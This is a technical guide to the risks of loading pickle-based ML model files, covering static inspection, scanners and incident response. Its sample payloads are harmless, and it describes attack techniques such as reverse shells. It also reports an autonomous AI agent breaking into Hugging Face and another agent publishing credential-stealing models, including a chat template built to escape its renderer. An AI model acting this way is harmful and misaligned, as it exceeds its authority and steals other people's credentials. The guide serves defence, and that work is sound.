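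A programmer would not have learned this from the helper's own description, which lists ten supported file types but not pickle. HiddenLayer rated the problem 7.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, assuming that a user has to open the file and that a successful attacker could then read data, change it and disrupt the system.

*Data File Viewer*, an extension by the developer adityachaudhary99 for the editors VS Code and Cursor, automatically loads a `.pkl` or `.joblib` file when the user clicks on it. The developer advertises "safe viewing" with read-only access, but warns further down the same page that opening these files executes Python code. Read-only access means that the viewer doesn't edit the file, but it doesn't limit what the pickle can do to the rest of the computer.

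The extension also creates what its developer calls an isolated Python environment. The isolation applies only to installed packages, so that the viewer's libraries don't conflict with the user's. Code in the environment still runs under the user's account and can normally read the user's documents and use their network connection.

*PyData Viewer*, another VS Code extension, loads a file with the Python installation on the user's machine, then shows the contents as a tree. Its developer, wcong, warns that loading can execute code. Its settings limit the output to about 5 MB and the tree to eight levels, but these limits apply only to the display, after the file has loaded. The refresh button decodes the file again, so a payload could run again each time the user presses it.

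Solidipes, a package for viewing research data, loads a pickled object with `pickle.load`. In a Jupyter notebook, its viewer then displays the object's type, followed by the object. The user might have noticed from the type that something was wrong, but the type appears only after any code in the file has run.

Spyder's Variable Explorer can save all the variables of a session in a `.spydata` file and load them later. Users can't tell from the extension that loading the file is risky, but Spyder's *Variable Explorer* guide compares the risk to that of any Python pickle and advises against loading such a file from any source the user doesn't fully trust.

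At least in 2020, displaying a variable in Spyder could also involve pickle. Spyder runs the user's code in a separate process, the kernel. According to a comment from that February, reproduced in Lightrun's *Copy file reference in variable explorer generates PicklingError*, the kernel serialized a value and Spyder deserialized it for display.

Not every viewer is unsafe. Hack Club's *PKL Viewer*, another VS Code extension, lists the opcodes by default without running them, and loads the file only if the user asks for a more readable view. The extensions by adityachaudhary99 and wcong are individual developers' projects, so they don't establish how most viewers behave, but they show that a user has to find out how a viewer works before opening a doubtful file with it. A neat tree of tensors usually means that something has loaded the file, whereas a list of opcodes can come from static inspection.

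### Two ways to pause during the load

It is possible to intervene in step 2, before a payload runs, by watching the loader instead of the model.

Python has offered one way since version 3.8. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, proposed audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls when a program does something of interest to a security team, such as importing a module or opening a network connection. One of these events, `pickle.find_class`, occurs when a pickle asks for a function or class by name. The following hook prints each request:

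```python
import pickle, sys

def report(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class":
        print("requested:", args)

sys.addaudithook(report)
pickle.loads(b"cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.")
```

The program prints `requested: ('os', 'system')`, then `hello world`. Python raises the event before it looks up the function, and REDUCE comes several opcodes later. This hook only reports the request, so the command still runs. If the hook raised an exception instead, loading would stop before `os.system` reached the stack.

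The event contains the names of the module and function but not the arguments. `os.system` is alarming with any argument, but the danger of a function that opens files depends on which file it opens. Dower describes `find_class` as the sign that distinguishes code execution from normal loading, but harmless PyTorch models need it too. Loading an ordinary state dict without restrictions produces an event for `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, so whoever writes the hook has to decide which names to accept.

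Some loads don't produce the event. Python's standard `find_class` method raises it, so a program that replaces that method and looks up names itself, like the sample restricted loader in Python's documentation, may never trigger it. An empty log is therefore meaningful only if the user knows which loader ran.

A hook also runs in the same process as the code it monitors. In *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022), Python's developers warned that malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks of the kind in the example, even though Dower's design provides no way to remove a hook. With the standard loader, a hook that aborts on an unexpected name still acts in time, because the event for a payload's first function comes before the payload has run. A hook that only writes a log lets the payload start, and the payload may then interfere with the rest of the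 log.

Dower intended hooks mainly for logging. Earlier attempts to build a sandbox inside Python had all failed, because Python's normal work depends on many of the functions a sandbox would need to block. He also argued that detecting an intrusion matters far more than preventing it early, since prevention tends to push attackers towards methods that are harder to notice. That argument makes sense for a company monitoring thousands of programs, but it is weaker for someone with one doubtful file, who can prevent the problem by not loading it.

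The other way to pause is to use the readable version of the loader, which a programmer can start explicitly with `pickle._Unpickler(f).load()`. A debugger can pause inside this loader because it is written in Python. A breakpoint on the line where REDUCE calls the function would show `os.system` and its arguments, `('echo hello world',)`, just before the call, whereas the audit event doesn't show the arguments.

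A breakpoint in `pickle.py` pauses loading only if the program uses the Python version of the loader. A normal `pickle.load` runs the C version, which finishes without pausing. A user could take the lack of a pause to mean that the file made no calls.

A breakpoint on REDUCE also misses imports and the other opcodes that can run code, so the user would need breakpoints on those too. Loading a large, harmless model may then pause hundreds of times as its tensors are rebuilt, and with a malicious file, one careless click on continue can run the payload. Breakpoints are useful for studying the pickle machine with a harmless file, but static inspection is safer for a suspicious one because it shows the opcodes and their arguments without executing them.

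### After a suspicious load

If someone has already loaded a suspicious file, examining the model and the machine can still provide evidence. An object of the wrong type, a method from an unexpected module, or weights that differ from the published ones are worth recording because they may show that the file was malicious. The file could still be malicious if the model has none of these signs, so the investigation has to extend beyond the model.

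Another security company, Rapid7, found malicious `.pth` files on Hugging Face. When a user loaded one with `torch.load`, the pickle ran shell commands that downloaded and started separate Linux programs. Those programs contacted the attacker's server through Cloudflare Tunnel, which disguised where the traffic was going. Closing Python might not have stopped them, and the best evidence was in the list of running processes, the newly created files and the network logs.

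Heimes (2021), who was responsible for deciding on Dower's proposal, wrote that audit hooks can help people analyse an event afterwards. But the hooks have to be in place before the model is loaded, and he noted that some may not fire while Python is shutting down. Logs stored on another machine are more trustworthy than logs the payload could have edited.

Investigators can also look for known traces. ReversingLabs published hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for four malicious files, the names of the two repositories, and the internet address that the reverse shell contacted. A match is strong evidence of that attack. A different attacker would leave different traces, so finding no match rules out very little.

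The safest assumption is that the payload did everything the loading program had permission to do. Wiz's *Malicious AI models bypass Picklescan detection*, an entry in a catalogue of security incidents, describes the effect of the nullifAI payload as unauthorised system access. An attacker with that access could copy saved passwords, cloud keys and the tokens that let programs log in without a password, and could still use them after the model file was deleted.

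The first step is to disconnect the machine from the network, which cuts off a reverse shell. Leaving it switched on preserves evidence in memory, including programs that exist only there. The user should keep a copy of the file for investigators and record when it was loaded and under which account, but should not load it again to see whether the problem recurs. The user or an administrator can then use a clean machine to revoke and replace every password, key and token the payload could have reached. Reinstalling the affected machine is safer than trying to delete everything the payload left behind.

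Models that the same process saved after the load may also be infected. In the second part of their article, Trail of Bits demonstrated a payload that copies itself into later versions of the model, so a fine-tuned model can infect the computer of the next person who loads it. The team should warn anyone who received such a file and go back to copies from before the suspicious load.

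## Finding every step in an ML workflow that loads a file

A model usually passes through several programs between a public download site and a running service, and more than one of them may load it. One script converts the file, another fine-tunes the model, a third measures its accuracy, and a server loads it again at every restart. Someone who is careful about the first load can easily miss the rest. The most reliable way to find them is to follow one model through the whole workflow and write down every file that a program opens.

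### What to ask at each step

The steps that usually load a file are download, conversion to another format, fine-tuning, resumed training, evaluation and serving. The list should include small files, such as optimizer state, preprocessing settings and cached data, as well as the model. For each file, the team needs to know who could have written it, which process opens it, and what that process can access.

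The possible writers include everyone who could have replaced or altered the file after its author saved it, such as a colleague with write access to a shared folder or someone who broke into the publisher's account. Altering an existing pickle is easy. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) modified PyTorch models from Hugging Face to carry a harmless payload that wrote a small text file. The payload worked in 7,646 of 8,058 files, and most failures were due to missing libraries.

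A download tool that only copies bytes doesn't open the pickle, so a malicious file can sit on a disk without doing anything. But many tools download and load a model in one call. For example, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single PyTorch Hub command fetches a model from a GitHub repository and builds it with a script from the same repository.

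What a process can reach depends on its account's permissions, the credentials it can read and the machines it can contact. People tend to underestimate that reach when the program has a modest job. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a worker process that handled datasets. The attack began with a file from outside, although it did not use pickle. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two methods of entry, and the security company Elastic explains that both exploited the same dataset loader. The agent first read files on the worker, then ran code there, collected credentials and moved into several clusters of servers. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the breach affected some internal databases and service credentials.

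### One model from download to serving

Suppose a company wants to sort customers' messages by topic. It downloads a text classifier that is available only as a pickle, converts it to safetensors, fine-tunes it on its own messages and puts it on a server. The map of its pickle files might look like this:

| Step | File | Who could have written it | Process that opens it | What the process can reach |
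|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | `pytorch_model.bin` | the publisher, or anyone with access to the publisher's account | none, because the tool only copies it | nothing yet |
| Conversion | `pytorch_model.bin` | the same people | a script on an engineer's laptop | her documents, saved passwords and the company's code |
| Fine-tuning | `vocab.pkl`, a word list from the same download | the same people | a training job on a GPU server | customers' messages and cloud storage keys |
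| Resumed training | `last.ckpt`, from an earlier run | the earlier run, or anyone who can write to the shared checkpoint folder | the training job, now on four machines | the same data and keys, from every machine |
| Evaluation | `baseline.joblib`, an older classifier | another team, or whoever supplied that team's files | a nightly test job | the private test set and the results |
| Serving | `labels.pkl`, the topic names | the training job, or anyone who can write to the model store | the web service, at every restart | incoming messages and the customer database |

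The company converted the model to stop using pickle, but the conversion script had to load the original file, and it ran with all the engineer's permissions. If that load was harmless, the new safetensors file is an improvement. But four other pickle files remain in the workflow, and someone who sees `model.safetensors` in the folder may think the problem is gone.

The rows where a stranger could have written the file and the process has valuable access need attention first. Here, those are the conversion and `vocab.pkl`. The second is less obvious because it is only a small word list, but the training job that loads it can read every customer's messages. `labels.pkl` comes from a more trustworthy source, but it seems unwise to store topic names in a file that can run code beside the customer database when JSON could hold them.

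An attack at one step can also affect whether files are safe to load at later steps. If a payload steals the engineer's credentials during conversion, the attacker may be able to write to the checkpoint folder, so `last.ckpt` can no longer be treated as purely internal.

Some malicious models do harm only after they are loaded. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, a detector that runs a model and records its system calls. Of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face in a spring 2026 scan, 22 acted during loading and 19 acted only when a program used the loaded object. Some harmless models also load a second pickle when they first make a prediction. A map that stops once the server has started would miss these cases, so the team should also record where each loaded object goes next.

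### Where the trust boundary lies

A trust boundary is the point where data from someone a team has no reason to trust enters a program that runs with the team's privileges. A pickle file crosses that boundary when a program loads it, so each step in the example that loads a file from outside crosses it, even if the company has had the file for months.

Treating a pickle model file as data and reviewing it less strictly than code is a mistake, because its instructions run with the rights of the user who loads it. If a stranger sent the company a ten-line Python script, an engineer would probably read it before running it on a server that holds customer data. Many companies also require a second person to approve any change to their own code. Yet an engineer may load a 400 MB model from the same stranger after checking only its download count. Nobody can review 100 million numbers by eye,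 but the instructions are a much smaller part of the file and should still be reviewed.

Digregorio and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the risks of sharing code far more thoroughly than those of sharing models. They compared five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites, and found that most addressed security only partially, often leaving it to the user. Among the sites, Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle imports, while Kaggle does not publicly document either scan.

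One study found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let code run in features promoted as secure, including the "safe mode" of the Keras framework. Its survey of practitioners found that such security language led people to trust the settings. A site may then rely on its users to be careful while they rely on the site to protect them.

Many companies keep their own mirrors of public models. After a few months, a file named `classifier_v2.bin` in company storage looks like the company's own work, even though someone else wrote it. Recording the original source and date next to each file takes little effort and prevents this confusion.

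### Loads hidden inside library calls

Searching the team's own code for calls such as `pickle.load`, `torch.load`, `joblib.load`, `dill.load`, `pandas.read_pickle`, and `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle=True` will find the obvious loads. PyTorch also recommends TorchFix, a tool that finds calls to `torch.load` that don't explicitly set `weights_only`, the option that turns on the restricted loader. Loads inside installed libraries need a separate search, because the team's own code may contain only a harmless-sounding call such as `from_pretrained`.

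One of the real attacks that Ali and Case found used such a call. A repository uploaded in March 2026 supposedly contained a version of the language model Qwen2, whose weights would have taken up about 300 MB, but its model file was 10.2 kB. When the researchers loaded it with `AutoModel.from_pretrained`, a standard function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the pickle inside started a reverse shell. None of the site's scanners had flagged the repository. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, though that count doesn't show how many of them loaded the file.

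PyTorch Lightning hides loads in another part of the workflow. This framework manages the training loop, so a programmer can resume a run by giving it the path of a checkpoint. The security flaws described in CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025) were in five components that loaded files without requiring any restriction:

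- the integration with DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs, which loads checkpoints and optimizer states
- a function that loads checkpoints for training spread over several machines
- a "lazy" loading function, which puts off loading parts of a model
- a storage module that accepts files from disk, remote servers or memory
- a class that passes data directly to Python's pickle module

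Because of the storage module, what looks like a local path in a script could be a file on somebody else's server. With the lazy function, the file may load later than the line that seems to load it. In a distributed job, a malicious checkpoint could reach several machines at once.

The note describes missing protection and does not report any attacks. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer found the flaws, and CERT Coordination Center first notified the developer, Lightning AI, in April 2024. Lightning AI had not provided a statement when the center published the note almost a year later. The center's advice includes setting `weights_only=True` whenever a file should contain only weights. The Next Web (2026) reports a separate problem in spring 2026, when attackers compromised the Lightning package itself for 42 minutes. This threatened people who installed the package during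 that time, whether or not they loaded a model.

PyTorch's restricted default protects a user only if the library that calls PyTorch doesn't override it. Kellas and colleagues describe `ner-english-fast`, a model for the text-processing library flair that finds names of people and places in English text and has over a million downloads. The documented way to load it is to call `SequenceTagger.load`. The model needs functions that aren't on PyTorch's short list of allowed ones, so flair turns off `weights_only` to load it. Upgrading PyTorch to get the new default therefore doesn't protect the user, and nothing in the user's own script shows why.

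The flair developers used the unrestricted setting because their own models would otherwise have stopped working. This particular model is harmless, but to confirm that, the researchers had to review its operations and check them against the library's source code, which few users will do. The loading function applies the unrestricted setting to every file it opens, including files from strangers.

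Other library developers face the same pressure. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used something the restricted loader would block. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. A library that wants to support such models has to permit more functions or turn the restriction off, which takes one line of code.

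To find hidden loads, a team can run its workflow once with a harmless model and an audit hook like the one in the previous section. This version prints the chain of calls that led to each request for a function or class:

```python
import sys, traceback

def report(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class":
        traceback.print_stack()

sys.addaudithook(report)
```

The output begins with a line in the team's script and continues through the library to the function that loads the pickle. It can be very long, because loading one model may involve looking up dozens of functions. The hook covers only code that runs, so the trial should include a resumed run and a few predictions. A separately started process needs its own copy of the hook, and a loader that looks up names in its own way may produce no event. Even so, the trial will often reveal loads that a text search missed.

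### Files from inside the organisation

An insider could put code even in `last.ckpt`, which looks like one of the safest files in the example because the company's own training job saved it. When PyTorch announced its safer default, it cited an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints. Those checkpoints would have looked like normal output from the company's own work.

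The announcement mentions the case in a single sentence and doesn't explain how the intern got access to the checkpoints or how much harm the intern did. PyTorch had been warning users about the new default since version 2.4, so the case illustrated a known danger and probably wasn't the main reason for the change. This limited evidence still shows that an attack through internal checkpoints is more than a theoretical possibility.

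Many organisations control changes to code much more closely than changes to checkpoints. A version-control system records who changed each line of code, and a colleague may have to approve the change. A checkpoint folder on shared storage may let anyone in the department overwrite a file, without keeping the old version. An insider who couldn't get malicious code past a reviewer could put it in a checkpoint instead. For internal files, it is therefore useful to check who has write access to the location where they are stored.

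### How many malicious models people have found

Security researchers have used different methods to count malicious models on Hugging Face. Casey and colleagues traced the loading of 12,973 model files and found 14 malicious ones. Ali and Case cite a larger search with the tool MalHug. Their own scan covered 105,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and they then continued scanning until 19 August.

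| Count | Models examined | Malicious | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 | 14 | 930 |
| MalHug, 2024 | over 705,000 | 91 | 7,700 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 2,100 |

The rates don't show a trend, because the samples and the definitions of "malicious" differ. Most of the recent finds seem to be tests or demonstrations. Ali and Case classified only two of their first 41 models, and two of the next 105, as real-world malware. In the 2024 study, one payload printed "pwnd!" and another listed the files in a folder, but nine of the 14 opened a backdoor to the user's machine.

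Real attacks have turned up for years. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the software security company JFrog, describes an earlier pickle model that gave an attacker a shell on any machine that loaded it. Rapid7 mentions pickle files whose payloads used Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, toolkits that both professional testers and criminals use to control other computers.

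The counts are probably too low. Ali and Case also ran four other scanners on 10,000 of their models and checked every warning by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, and ModelShield had caught only five of them. Two of the three it missed crashed before their payloads could run.

Counting scanner warnings instead would produce a much larger error in the other direction. The four scanners had flagged 565 models to find those eight. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of recent, popular repositories and found them all harmless. Most were versions of the YOLO image-recognition model that legitimately used a function the scanner flagged as dangerous.

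Malware also turns up in formats other than pickle. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a search of Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public model repositories found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. The attackers hid a Windows program at the end of the file and later changed the model's settings so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. A person, or an AI agent acting for them, still had to run that command, whereas a pickle payload runs when the file is loaded.

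A single model picked at random therefore poses little danger. An automated evaluation service that loads 5,000 new models might expect about two malicious ones at the spring 2026 rate, though probably not real malware. The average is less useful for judging a file that a stranger sent in a message, because the stranger chose both the file and the recipient. There, who sent the file and what the loading process can access matter more than any site-wide rate.

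### Credential stealers published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog reported that an AI agent had built and published models designed to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the first model, a fake version of the language model Llama, was built to run code in three ways, only one of which used pickle.

The pickle route was two `.bin` files containing the payload, one of them in PyTorch's older format. The restricted loading that PyTorch 2.6 and later use by default blocks both. Another route used ordinary Python files in the repository, which the model's `config.json` pointed to. If the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, which permits code from the repository, these files ran before any weights were read. The last route was the chat template, a short text that arranges a conversation into the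 form a model expects. It was written to break out of the program that fills it in. The Transformers library blocks this, but some servers process templates without the same protection.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A map that lists only pickle files would also have missed this model, so each row should also record any code and templates that the loading program takes from the repository.

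The payload looked for passwords in environment variables and the token that lets a program control a Kubernetes cluster, both of which a server process can typically reach. It sent the results to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company whose servers download models from Hugging Face can't simply block the site, but ThreatRoundup suggests allowing downloads and blocking uploads.

The campaign did little known damage. The payload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case still matters for the counts above because an agent that can build, upload and test such models makes it easy to produce many more.

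### When loading the team's own files is reasonable

Many loads involve files that the team itself wrote a few minutes earlier. For example, a training job may save a checkpoint every half hour and reload the latest one after a crash. Pickle is most convenient for this kind of work. The risk is often very small because, when the same account owns the script and the checkpoint, anyone who can alter the checkpoint can probably alter the script too. Replacing pickle would then still leave an attacker the easier option of altering the script.

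That argument holds only if nobody outside the job can write to the checkpoint folder between the save and the load. If the code has strict controls and the folder doesn't, the checkpoint becomes the easier target, as it may have been at ByteDance. The script must also load a specific file that it saved, because a script that takes the newest file in the folder will load any newer file that someone puts there.

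The process that loads a file should have no more access than the process that saved it. When a student reloads a checkpoint from their own experiment, both processes have the same access. But if a production server later loads that checkpoint, anyone who could tamper with the experiment may gain the server's access to customer data.

Finally, the program that saved the file must not have loaded an untrusted pickle, since a payload can copy itself into models the program saves later. The example workflow fails this test because its fine-tuning job loaded `vocab.pkl` from the original download. The company can't treat the job's checkpoints as its own work until someone has examined that file.

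## Examining a file without loading it

The company in the last example can read the imports and arguments in the opcodes of `vocab.pkl` without running anything in the file. This static inspection takes a few minutes for an ordinary model. Scanners automate it, but they miss some malicious files and flag many harmless ones.

### From the download to the pickles inside

The recipient should work on a copy in a new folder and record the original's hash, so that colleagues can confirm which file the findings apply to. It is best to work in a plain terminal, because some editors and viewers load a pickle when the user clicks on it.

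The first few bytes identify a file's format more reliably than its extension does. In Python, `open("model.bin", "rb").read(16)` displays them without interpreting them. The numbers in this table are hexadecimal byte values.

| First bytes | Probable format | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `PK`, 03, 04 | a zip archive, the normal output of `torch.save` | list the contents |
| 80, then 02 to 05 | a bare pickle, or PyTorch's older format | disassemble it |
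| a printable character such as `(` or `c` | possibly a pickle in protocol 0 or 1 | try to disassemble it |
| 1F 8B, `BZh`, FD `7zXZ`, or 78 | compressed data, common with joblib | decompress a copy and check again |
| `7z`, BC, AF | a 7z archive, which `torch.load` does not open | extract a copy, and ask why the publisher used it |
| 93 `NUMPY` | a NumPy array | read the header, where the type `O` means pickled objects |
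| `GGUF`, or eight bytes of length and then `{` | GGUF or safetensors | no pickle expected |

PyTorch treats a file as a zip archive only if it starts with the four-byte marker in the first row. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization*, Python's own test accepts the marker anywhere in the file. Two programs can therefore read the same file differently, so the recipient needs to know how the program that will load the file would read it.

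Python can list and extract a zip archive from the command line:

```
python -I -m zipfile -l model.pth
python -I -m zipfile -e model.pth extracted
```

The `-I` option stops Python from looking for modules in the current folder. Without it, a file named `argparse.py` in the download could run in place of the standard module of that name.

An ordinary PyTorch archive has one pickle, `data.pkl`, but archives in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that includes the model's code, have several. The example in PyTorch's *serialization.md* contains `data.pkl`, `constants.pkl` and two files ending in `.debug_pkl`, which a search for `*.pkl` would miss. Checking the first bytes of every file outside the `data/` folder is safer.

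PyTorch's older format has no archive to list. It consists of five pickles in a row followed by the raw numbers, and the model is in the fourth. Python's command-line disassembler stops after the first pickle, which contains only a number identifying the format, so a careless reader might conclude that the file is empty and harmless. A short script shows all five:

```python
import pickletools

with open("old_model.bin", "rb") as f:
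    for number in range(5):
        pickletools.dis(f)
```

Joblib files are harder to inspect this way because joblib writes the raw numbers of an array between the opcodes. The disassembler reads these numbers as opcodes and usually stops with an error. Its output then covers only the part of the file before the first array, and a harmful call could come later.

### Reading an ordinary state dict

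To disassemble an extracted pickle, the recipient runs `python -I -m pickletools -a data.pkl`. The `-a` option adds a short description to each opcode. Python's *pickletools* also documents `-o`, which saves the output to a file. A similar command with `pickle` instead of `pickletools` would load the file.

The smallest useful example is a dictionary with one tensor of two zeros, saved with `torch.save({"bias": torch.zeros(2)}, "tiny.pth")`. Its disassembly is below, without the raw bytes and the BINPUT lines, which only store objects in the memo:

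```
  0: PROTO      2
  2: EMPTY_DICT
  5: BINUNICODE 'bias'
 16: GLOBAL     'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
 51: MARK
 52:     MARK
 53:         BINUNICODE 'storage'
 67:         GLOBAL     'torch FloatStorage'
 89:         BINUNICODE '0'
 97:         BINUNICODE 'cpu'
107:         BININT1    2
109:         TUPLE
112:     BINPERSID
113:     BININT1    0
115:     BININT1    2
117:     TUPLE1
120:     BININT1    1
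122:     TUPLE1
125:     NEWFALSE
126:     GLOBAL     'collections OrderedDict'
153:     EMPTY_TUPLE
154:     REDUCE
157:     TUPLE
160: REDUCE
163: SETITEM
164: STOP
```

The number on the left is the opcode's position in the file. The three GLOBAL lines each import a name, and the two REDUCE lines call two of them. The first call creates an empty `OrderedDict` for the tensor's hooks. The second runs `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with the block of numbers called `0`, a starting position of 0, a size of 2, a stride of 1, False for training and the empty dictionary. SETITEM then stores the tensor under the name `bias`.

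Disassembling a model with 300 tensors produces thousands of lines, but the list of imports hardly grows, because Python writes each name once and then reuses the object from the memo. The state dict of a real network also ends with a BUILD opcode, because PyTorch attaches version information to the dictionary. BUILD is therefore not suspicious by itself.

### Reading one with an unexpected import

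The next file builds the same dictionary, but someone has added a harmless call to `print`:

```
  0: PROTO      2
  2: GLOBAL     '__builtin__ print'
 21: BINUNICODE 'hello world'
 37: TUPLE1
 38: REDUCE
 39: POP
 40: EMPTY_DICT
 43: BINUNICODE 'bias'
 54: GLOBAL     'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
```

The rest is the same as before. `__builtin__` is an old name for the module that contains Python's built-in functions. The import stands out first because rebuilding a tensor doesn't require printing. The string just after it is the argument, which in a real attack might be a shell command, a web address or a long run of scrambled text. Then POP discards the result, so the call contributes nothing to the model.

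Code added crudely to a pickle can leave other traces. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a tool inserting a call in front of a finished pickle. PROTO, which normally comes first, then appears in the middle of the file. The call's result also stays on the stack, so pickletools reports an error that the stack is not empty after STOP. The normal loader ignores the leftover object. A careful attacker would avoid both traces, so their absence is weak evidence that a file is safe.

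### Listing the names and comparing them

For a large file, a script can collect the imports:

```python
import pickletools

with open("data.pkl", "rb") as f:
    for opcode, arg, position in pickletools.genops(f):
        if opcode.name in ("GLOBAL", "INST", "STACK_GLOBAL"):
            print(position, opcode.name, arg)
```

With the ordinary state dict, it prints the three names. For STACK_GLOBAL it prints `None`, and the reader has to find the module and object names earlier in the disassembly. The default protocol of `torch.save` doesn't have this opcode, so finding it in a PyTorch file means the author chose a newer protocol or something other than the usual saving code wrote the opcodes.

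A state dict needs very few names. According to the comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the restricted loader accepts PyTorch's own data types, the functions in `torch._utils` that begin with `_rebuild`, `torch.nn.Parameter`, and the Python classes `OrderedDict` and `Counter`. The recipient can compare the names in a file with this list. The PyTorch function `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` also does this by reading the opcodes and returning every name outside the list. "Unsafe" in the function's name means only that a name is not on the list. According to PyTorch, the function does not report classes that a pickle constructs while it loads.

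Kellas and colleagues counted the imports in popular models from 16 libraries. For 12 of the libraries, the count was three to five. Models saved whole, with their custom classes, needed many more. The speech library PyAnnote had 18, flair had 34, and the image-recognition library YOLOv11 had 63. With a list that long, the recipient has to look up each unfamiliar name in the library's source code, check what it does when called, and check whether the arguments make sense.

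Some names are ambiguous even then. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives the example of `getattr`, a built-in function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but Hugging Face's Transformers library also writes it into `training_args.bin`, a very common settings file. The import alone doesn't show whether the use is harmful, so the reader has to find the call in the disassembly and check what `getattr` fetches and from which object.

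### Two tools that make the opcodes easier to read

Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, translates a pickle into ordinary Python code. It has its own version of the pickle machine, which uses symbolic execution: where the real machine would call a function, Fickling writes the call down as an expression and continues with that expression on its stack. The `echo` example from Python's documentation comes out roughly like this:

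```python
from os import system
_var0 = system('echo hello world')
result = _var0
```

None of the file's code has run, and a Python programmer can see the problem immediately. The project's PyPI page, *Fickling*, describes a `--trace` option that also follows the opcodes without executing them. Fickling can also recognise eight PyTorch file layouts and report when a file fits more than one. Some of the zip layouts are similar, so a double match can be harmless, but a file that is both a zip archive and a bare pickle is suspicious.

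Fickling's `--check-safety` option checks the translated code for dangerous functions and for results that the rest of the pickle never uses, like the discarded result of `print` above. In the sample report, the verdict is "OVERTLY_MALICIOUS" for a pickle that calls `eval` on the text `[5, 6, 7, 8]`, which only creates a list of four numbers. The verdict is still reasonable, because a legitimate model does not need `eval`, but it is based on the kind of call rather than on what the call would do. `fickling.load` loads the file if the check finds nothing, while `fickling.is_likely_safe` only checks it.

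PyTorch has a simpler viewer, which the user starts with `python -m torch.utils.show_pickle`. It runs the version of the loader written in Python but replaces `find_class`, the method that looks up names. The replacement, defined in PyTorch's *show_pickle.py*, imports nothing. It returns a dummy class that stores the module and name it stands for, and calling that class produces another dummy that stores the arguments. For the `echo` example, the viewer prints `os.system('echo hello world',)` without running the command.

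The viewer displays only the finished object, so if a pickle makes a call and discards the result, the dummy for that call disappears too. The file with the added `print` therefore looks the same as the ordinary state dict, although the disassembly shows the call. The viewer is convenient for reading a model's structure but unsuitable as a safety check. It also shows only the first match when the user selects files in an archive with a wildcard, so the user must run a separate command for each pickle in a TorchScript archive.

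### How a scanner reaches its verdict

Most scanners automate the search for imported names. They find the pickles in a file or archive, go through the opcodes to collect the names, and look each one up on a denylist of forbidden callables. They generally consider only which functions the pickle imports, not how it uses them.

Picklescan is a small free program of this kind. In the sample report in PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, it identifies the import `__builtin__ eval` in a demonstration model and counts one infected file. It exits with code 0 if it found nothing, 1 if it found something and 2 if the scan failed.

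ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, also scans formats used by Keras and TensorFlow, and rates each finding at one of four severity levels. Protect AI's *ModelScan* lists a separate exit code, 3, for scans that received no supported files. A download script that rejects files only on code 1 would therefore accept a file that neither program could read. ModelScan's `--show-skipped` option lists the files it skipped.

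Hugging Face extracts the names with the same `genops` function as the script above. It displays them next to each pickle file on its site and highlights those that look suspicious, so a user can compare them with what the library needs before downloading anything. It also runs the antivirus program ClamAV, which Hugging Face says does not cover pickle exploits, and displays verdicts from other companies' scanners. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes one of these, a commercial scanner called Guardian. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and leaves the final check to the user.

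### Why denylists leave gaps

A complete denylist would have to include every harmful function in every library that a victim might have installed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls this impossible in practice, so the company added a check that uses an allowlist instead.

Security advisories support that argument. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) attributes a flaw in picklescan to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs and rates it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 0.0.22 fixed the flaw in March 2025. In December, GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) reported that the list lacked a module from Python's standard library. That library is public, well documented and present on nearly every machine with Python, so its modules should be the easiest to list.

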